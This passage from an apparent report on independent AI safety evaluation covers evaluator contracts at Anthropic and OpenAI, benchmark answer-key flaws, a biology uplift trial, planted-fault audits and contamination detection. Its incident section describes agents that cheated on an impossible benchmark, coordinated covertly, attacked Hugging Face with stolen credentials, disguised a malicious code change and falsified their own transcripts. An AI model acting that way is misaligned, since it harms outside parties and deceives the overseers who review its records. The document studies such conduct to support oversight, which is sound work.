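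The summer exercise at OpenAI had much weaker terms. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

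A developer can also leave evidence out of its report before anyone discusses redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of model use. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The contract should therefore let an evaluator comment on omissions as well as redactions.

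Reviewing a report before publication lets the developer correct errors and find secrets that the evaluator has included by accident. Few developers would open their most sensitive systems without this review. But a developer could also delay publication until a newer model had replaced the one in the report. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, private staff interviews, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A contract could secure timely publication by setting a deadline after which the evaluator may publish.

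Someone other than the manager under review should hear any disagreements that still arise. Under Transluce's agreement, they go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise its concerns directly with the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Because the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, it is less independent than an outside arbitrator, but it has less reason than a project manager to protect a particular team. An evaluator with no route of appeal may have to report that it can't rule out a problem because it couldn't get the evidence.

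### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Earlier in October, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open.

The table takes Anthropic's terms from Reuters and Clubic, and OpenAI's from Transluce's announcement, the OpenAI and Apollo texts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means these accounts don't give the term.

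| Agreement | Duration | Scope | Contact with employees | Publication and redaction | Unreleased models | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | – | Narrow investigations; SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | Anthropic must approve publication | – | – |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | – | More information than tier 1 | – | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | – | – |
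| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR, six staff) | – | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly challenge | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams, but not model architecture | – |
| OpenAI and Apollo (six staff) | Four months | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Selected models and checkpoints | – |
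| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; alignment | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Internal models and systems | – |
| OpenAI and METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | – | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Checkpoints from that run | – |
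| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Researchers approved by OpenAI | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about it | OpenAI contact, executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's promise not to veto findings doesn't cover its lowest tier. If SecureBio publishes nothing about the August report, the public won't know whether SecureBio had nothing to add or Anthropic withheld approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

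Apollo's agreement with OpenAI protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the supporting evidence, and readers would then have to trust Apollo. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee's warning could therefore lead Apollo to a problem without appearing in its report.

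Transluce's agreement has a more serious gap. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. The board committee will see the full findings, but the public, including customers and outside researchers, will learn nothing from the report about internal-only models, the blind spot described in the opening section.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

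Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the November agreements were much narrower. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, points to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said that evaluators running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

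OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

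The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the promise, and Transluce's description of its access supports them. The lack of standards is a weak defence, because a month earlier Anthropic had given METR access much closer to an employee's. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

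Evaluators can still answer useful questions with narrower access. Apollo doesn't need to read staff messages to find out whether training rewarded subversion, provided it gets the right training records. But an evaluator limited to agreed models, periods and people is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the contract.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

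Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

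The three also published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and said Wang had notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. They asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning its partnerships with evaluators.

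OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

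The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers shared, and the researchers say OpenAI never told them. OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR, so the researchers' fear that the company would end the relationship has so far proved wrong.

The dispute could still make interviews less useful, because employees who have read Korbak's account may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, even if OpenAI dismissed him for a good reason. Developers can reduce that fear by putting in writing what employees may share and by allowing private interviews, as METR proposed. Apollo's terms require its researchers to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. That would give employees who aren't on the list good reason not to contact Apollo with a concern about OpenAI's management.

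## What the results are checked against

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish can still reach the wrong verdict if its ground truth contains errors. For some questions, a computer can check a result in seconds, for example by comparing a number with an answer key. For others, such as whether a model would help a beginner make a virus, evaluators have to run an experiment with people. The quick checks contain more mistakes than many benchmark users assume, and the experiments can be too small to give a clear answer.

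### Answer keys

An answer key shows whether a model's final answer matches the recorded one, but not how the model reached it. Errors get into keys even when specialists write them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer and scores either one point or none.

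In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42 per cent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores are higher on the corrected version, but that models rank similarly.

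The faulty key therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but it made all of them look less capable than they were. Underestimating capability is the dangerous error for a safety claim. If a developer promises that its model correctly answers fewer than 20 per cent of a set of hazardous questions, a faulty key can keep a capable model's score under that threshold.

The 42 per cent applies to the whole benchmark, because Epoch reviewed all of it. Outsiders can check few of the corrections, since Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. Keeping the problems private helps keep them out of training data, but it also means fewer people can notice a mistake.

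### Tests that run the model's code

Programming benchmarks usually run the code a model writes and check what it does. Unlike an answer key, a good test of this kind accepts any solution that works. But a test can be too strict and reject correct solutions, or too lax and accept wrong ones.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts to screen out unfair problems. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the slowdown.

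OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests require a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. One of these problems came from a fix for three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

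OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 flawed problems are 16 per cent of the full 500. That is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, where tests that accept wrong answers are most likely to be. Even so, a model that scores 80.9 per cent fails only about 95 problems, so the 82 could account for most of its failures.

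OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In a separate review, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

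Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. If engineers had checked a random sample of 59 of those 445 tasks and found none broken, OpenAI could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of them, or about 22 tasks, were broken. It would also be better for someone other than a developer to run such audits, because a developer whose models are scored on the test benefits when people blame low scores on the questions.

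### What 30 per cent broken tasks do to a score of 80.3

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. On 731 tasks, 80.3 per cent means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks, more than the number of failures.

OpenAI found that some of the broken tests reject right answers and others are lax, meaning they accept wrong ones. Its agents named lax tests as the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and its engineers did so in 9.4 per cent. If the broken tests only rejected right answers, every pass would be genuine, but any of the failures might have been a success. If they were all lax, as many as 219 of the passes might be false, though every failure would be genuine.

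| Assumption about the broken tasks | Possible share of tasks the model really solved |
|---|---|
| All 30 per cent reject right answers | 80.3 to 100 per cent |
| All 30 per cent accept wrong answers | 50.3 to 80.3 per cent |
| 4.1 per cent accept wrong answers, the rest reject right ones | 76.2 to 100 per cent |
| 9.4 per cent accept wrong answers, the rest reject right ones | 70.9 to 100 per cent |

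The true score is probably well within these limits. Because strict tests and unclear instructions are more common than lax tests, the reported score is more likely to be too low than too high. But a model that failed all 219 broken tasks could not have scored above 70 per cent, so this one must have passed at least 75 of them. It may have guessed the missing details, met a lax test, or seen the solution before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

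An evaluator who has a list of the broken tasks can remove them and score the model again. Without such a list, broken tasks matter more as models improve, because they could explain a larger share of the failures. They could explain at most 219 of the 561 failures of a model that scored 23.3 per cent, but every failure of a model that scored 80.3 per cent.

### Proofs and graders

A formal proof is the most reliable ground truth in use. FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean and needs no answer key, so Epoch AI could use problems that nobody had solved. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Epoch AI links to the Lean proof and the full record of its own models' attempts where these have been published, so other mathematicians can examine them. The weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean, because if the translator makes a mistake, the computer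 will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Formal proof also can't yet be used to check that a model does not deceive its users, because nobody knows how to state that claim as a theorem.

Experts can grade answers that have no answer key or test to check them against. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to review proofs written by AI. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. An evaluator can address this by setting the standard before grading starts and reporting two scores, one that counts borderline answers as correct and one that counts them as incorrect.

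The choice of AI grader can also change a score, and AI graders don't always agree with people. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' on the type of flaw in 74 per cent of cases. The engineers found several flaws in the same task more often than the agents did.

### Human baselines

A human baseline can settle whether a model does better or faster than particular people, under particular conditions. METR's "time horizon", one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, depends on baselines throughout. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of that time:

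> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each model. The 50 per cent time horizon is e^(a/b), the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. If every human time were twice its true value, every model's horizon would double, but the rate of progress would look the same.

Errors in the human times would distort the trend more if they affected only the long tasks, because those tasks largely determine the results of the newest models. Long tasks also have the least data. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are too high, recent progress looks faster than it was, and if they are too low, it looks slower. The new suite did reduce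 the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though METR still calls the interval very wide. The interval also might not capture a consistent error in the estimated human times.

Measured times can be wrong too, in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts. If three people finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, the task counts as 8 hours long. If a fourth gives up after 20 hours, the task still counts as 8 hours long, although it is evidently harder than that. METR also thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people it tests know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

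Much of the gap exists because long baselines are expensive. But a report can at least state, for each task, whether the human time was measured or estimated, and how many people tried and failed.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, which is closer to what matters for misuse than a baseline is. If the organisers randomly assign access to the model, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from that access.

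Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

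The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

If 6.6 per cent is the true success rate without AI, that interval is consistent with the models cutting it to 1.6 per cent or raising it to 17 per cent. The result is compatible with no effect or a doubling, but is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for these models and these users.

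The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many in total as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

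The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose only after seeing how few people had succeeded. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main result happens to have the same upper limit, but it measures something different. The model's interval also includes the possibility of no benefit.

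Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

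A developer can't use this trial to show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. It used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since better tools or more practised users might achieve more. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design.

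### Records of a real incident

Incident records show what models did in situations that nobody designed to test their honesty. The best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, began with faulty ground truth. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

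METR and its Redwood Research colleague had two main sets of records: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their raw chains of thought. They established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

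To check how complete its records were, METR picked 100 of the board's messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in the period. But many transcripts had gaps, so they covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

The agents had also tried to falsify the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. An earlier message board was lost when OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July.

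METR used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, mostly to run the AI agents that did much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

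The investigation could establish what happened much better than why it happened. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, so METR couldn't put it in the same situation again to see how often it would attack. The agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the safeguards worked. METR wants full investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work, and says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

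Early conclusions from partial records can also be wrong. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and provided the larger set only after METR had pointed out gaps in its drafts. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report. Agreements for such work should therefore let investigators request more data after writing a first draft. METR also says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

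### Planted faults

An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with a model usually can't tell whether there was nothing to find. In a planted-fault exercise, the organiser knows what there is to find because someone has trained a fault into the model. The fault might be a habit of giving worse advice to people who mention a rival company. Evaluators have to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call a model built to show a dangerous tendency a "model organism".

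The exercise tests the evaluator's methods. If two teams examine the same models, one with access only to outputs and the other with access to activations as well, the difference in their findings shows how much the extra access helps. Evaluators could use that evidence when negotiating for access with a developer. METR and Redwood did something similar for monitoring systems when their researchers acted as a misbehaving model at Anthropic and OpenAI.

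A good exercise needs more than a few models. Even an evaluator that finds the fault in ten out of ten models can be 95 per cent confident only that it would catch at least 74 per cent of similar faults. The organiser should also include models with no planted fault, to count false alarms. If one real model in 20 has a certain fault, and an evaluator catches 90 per cent of faulty models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones, about two-thirds of the models it flags will be sound.

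The main doubt about these exercises is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. A fault trained in on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that emerged by accident. Evaluators who know that a fault exists may also search harder than in an ordinary audit. A high success rate is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. If an evaluator can't find planted faults, it gives little assurance when it finds nothing in a real model.

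### Passing a test and behaving well in use

Even a large trial or a test with a perfect answer key can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people think it measures. It is often the weakest part of a safety claim, because correcting the scoring cannot fix it.

The biology trial provides a rare measurement of the gap. Leading models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the volunteers with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of those without. In fact, 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without completed them. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a beginner may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong.

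Ease of grading also affects what a test measures. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with short answers, which are easy to mark, usually call for different skills from other mathematics. Time horizons are also easy to misread. A 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model can't necessarily work alone for that long, and in much real work a success rate of one half would be useless.

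The network-intrusion claim in the opening section has a clear ground truth, because the model either completes the exercise or doesn't. The evaluator's report should still list how the test differs from a real attack and state which way each difference is likely to push the result. For example, the test may overstate the danger if nobody defends the simulated network, or understate it if a real attacker would have better tools or a person to help.

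A score can also fail to reflect the behaviour that matters most. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked out early how to generate the correct flags for their tasks. They kept looking for other ways to cheat because they believed a grader would read their transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so an agent could have taken part in the attack, submitted its flag and received full marks.

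## Keeping test questions out of training data

A model can also get a perfect score through contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into its training data or into the pages it reads during the test.

Evaluators have most reason to worry about contamination when they test safeguards and behaviour, because it can make a model look safer than it is. If a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, a model trained on the test's own requests may refuse those and still answer others. Contamination in a capability test leads to an error on the cautious side. If the developer claims that its model can't break into networks, a model that has memorised the exercises will look more dangerous than it is.

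### How test material reaches a model

Test questions probably enter training data most often through direct copying, because developers train models on text from the web and many benchmarks are on public websites along with their answers. Sometimes a model trains on the source of a question even if the benchmark itself isn't in the training data. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, all 500 of that benchmark's problems come from 12 public software projects, so a model can learn a bug fix from the project itself. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) give two similar cases in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*: SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and MMLU, which includes questions from professional exams.

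Training data can also contain a test question in different words. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) separates exact copies from altered ones, such as paraphrases. Translation disguises a question further, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines this problem in Arabic. Test questions can also enter through synthetic data. Developers train models partly on exercises that other models wrote, and a model that has memorised a benchmark may write exercises very close to the originals.

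Running a test can also leak it, because an evaluator of a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them and train on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) faced this risk with the private questions they used in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They believed that developers don't usually train on such queries, but they held back a few questions that they never sent to anyone.

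A model with web access can find the answers during the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of this:

- The search results include links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier.
- A page gives away context about the question that narrows down the possible answers.
- A page contains both the question and its answer.

If an outside evaluator runs the search tool itself, it can check without the developer's help whether the model found the test's questions or answers online. It does this by saving every address and page the model opened and searching them for test material. If the developer runs the search tool, the evaluator needs the developer's logs.

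### How much exposure changes a score

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. To measure the effect, Singh (2026) leaked answers on purpose in *LeakScale*. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible options. The right option depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the task. He then trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each version received the facts for a different half of the tasks, so he could compare an exposed and an unexposed version on the same task.

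The unexposed versions scored about 25 per cent, as they would by guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks made little difference to the gain. When Singh changed the structure of the tasks but kept the same secret fact, exposure still added 2.8 to 5.6 points.

An evaluator can't subtract these figures from another model's score. Singh repeated each leaked record 32 times in training, and the effect on database tasks was more than three times as large for Gemma as for Mistral. A single copy in a vast training set may have a much smaller effect. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which one copy barely changed benchmark performance.

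### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test in the training data. Developers usually start with n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words:

1. Split each test question into all its overlapping *n*-word sequences.
2. Search the training data for each sequence.
3. Flag the question if one document contains a large enough share of them.

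*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a question as suspicious if more than 80 per cent of its eight-word sequences match the training data. A 20-word question has 13 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them and leaves five, or 38 per cent, so a single synonym can keep a copied question below the threshold. A substring search, which looks for one long run of identical characters, can miss a copied question for the same reason.

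Shorter sequences survive more editing. The developers of *IronLLM* (2026), a family of compact models, used five-word sequences, gave rare phrases more weight, and combined the question and answer in one score:

> Contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They counted a document as contaminated if its score reached 0.8 or its answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and they inspected borderline cases by hand. Without the extra weight for rare phrases, the 20-word question with one changed word would have an overlap of 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent. If the whole answer also matched, the score would be 0.77, just below the threshold, but the document would still count as contaminated because its answer overlap would be above 0.5.

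Overlap searches also raise false alarms. A reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if no question or answer has leaked.

Embedding search can find paraphrases. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The developer then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v*:

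> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score near 1 means the texts have similar meanings, but two independently written questions about compound interest may also score close to 1. The IronLLM developers therefore counted a match only if it tested the same thing as the benchmark question. Someone has to make that judgement, which gets expensive when a search returns thousands of near matches. The search can also miss translations if the embedding model handles the other language badly.

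Only the developer, or an evaluator with access to the full training data, can run these searches for a commercial model. If the test is private, the developer would also need to search without reading the questions. The evaluator could convert each word sequence in the test into a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into text, and the developer could compare these with hashes of its training data. This would find exact copies but not paraphrases.

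A canary string makes copies of a test easier to find. The benchmark's maker puts a unique random string on every page of the test, and developers remove any document that contains it from their training data. An outsider can also prompt a finished model to complete the string. If the model can, its training data almost certainly included a page with the string, though that page may only have discussed the benchmark. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on copies without it, or may not have memorised it.

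### Looking for signs of memorisation

Evaluators who can't see the training data can test whether the model treats a text as familiar. This is called membership inference. Min-K%, a well-known method from 2023, relies on the idea that unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model:

> Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Here *E* is the K per cent of tokens in text *x* to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. With K at 20, the score for a 100-token question is the average log-probability of its 20 least likely tokens. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text. The method requires token probabilities, so it needs grey-box access or published weights.

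Min-K%, a method for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, works badly. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested it on 11 open models with known training data. It scored a dataset used in training higher than one that wasn't 59.9 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.599), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the datasets not used in training, it detected only 13 per cent of those that were. One reason is that predictable text scores high whether or not the model was trained on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that Min-K% gets worse on paraphrases.

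A newer method, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence on a dataset item changes when it reads other examples from the same dataset beforehand. The examples usually help if the dataset is new to the model, but add little and can interfere if the model has memorised it. CoDeC's score is the share of items on which the examples reduce the model's confidence. CoDeC had an AUC of 0.961 in Lau and colleagues' comparison, but it also needs token probabilities.

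Lau and colleagues adapted this idea for evaluators who can see only a model's outputs. They choose 16 positions in each document and ask the model for the next token at each, once with related documents in front and once without. Among the answers that the extra text changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, the score is the share that became wrong. For one document in the model's training data, 11 answers became wrong and 2 became right, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a document outside the training data, 1 became wrong and 10 became right, for a score of 0.09. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries, and the method had an AUC of 0.952 on the open models.

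The method failed on commercial models. It needs the model to continue a text exactly where the text stops, which requires prefill, a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as assistants instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at about 1 per cent of positions. The results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models didn't clearly separate old datasets from new ones. Some providers have since withdrawn prefill from newer models.

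*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two versions of another method, dataset inference, under more realistic conditions. Dataset inference combines many weak signs of memorisation and compares the suspect dataset with a similar one that the model hasn't seen. Across 25 models, the three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks, or 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

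The methods produced both false positives and false negatives. The standard form of dataset inference wrongly reported that OLMo 2, an open model, had trained on parts of two benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues think it may have picked up differences in style or difficulty between those parts and the comparison set. The standard form also missed training on a medical exam in every medical model they tested. The other version generates its own comparison set, but a benchmark contains too little text for it to do this well. CoDeC gave similar scores to the parts of a benchmark that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. A positive result from any of these methods is a good reason to ask the developer for its records, but isn't enough to accuse it of training on a test.

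### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues found a way to limit false alarms. If a benchmark's questions are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that has memorised the file will find the published order more likely. In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator measures the model's log-probability for the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions *m* times, and measures it again each time:

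> p = (1 + number of shuffles more likely than the published order) / (m + 1)

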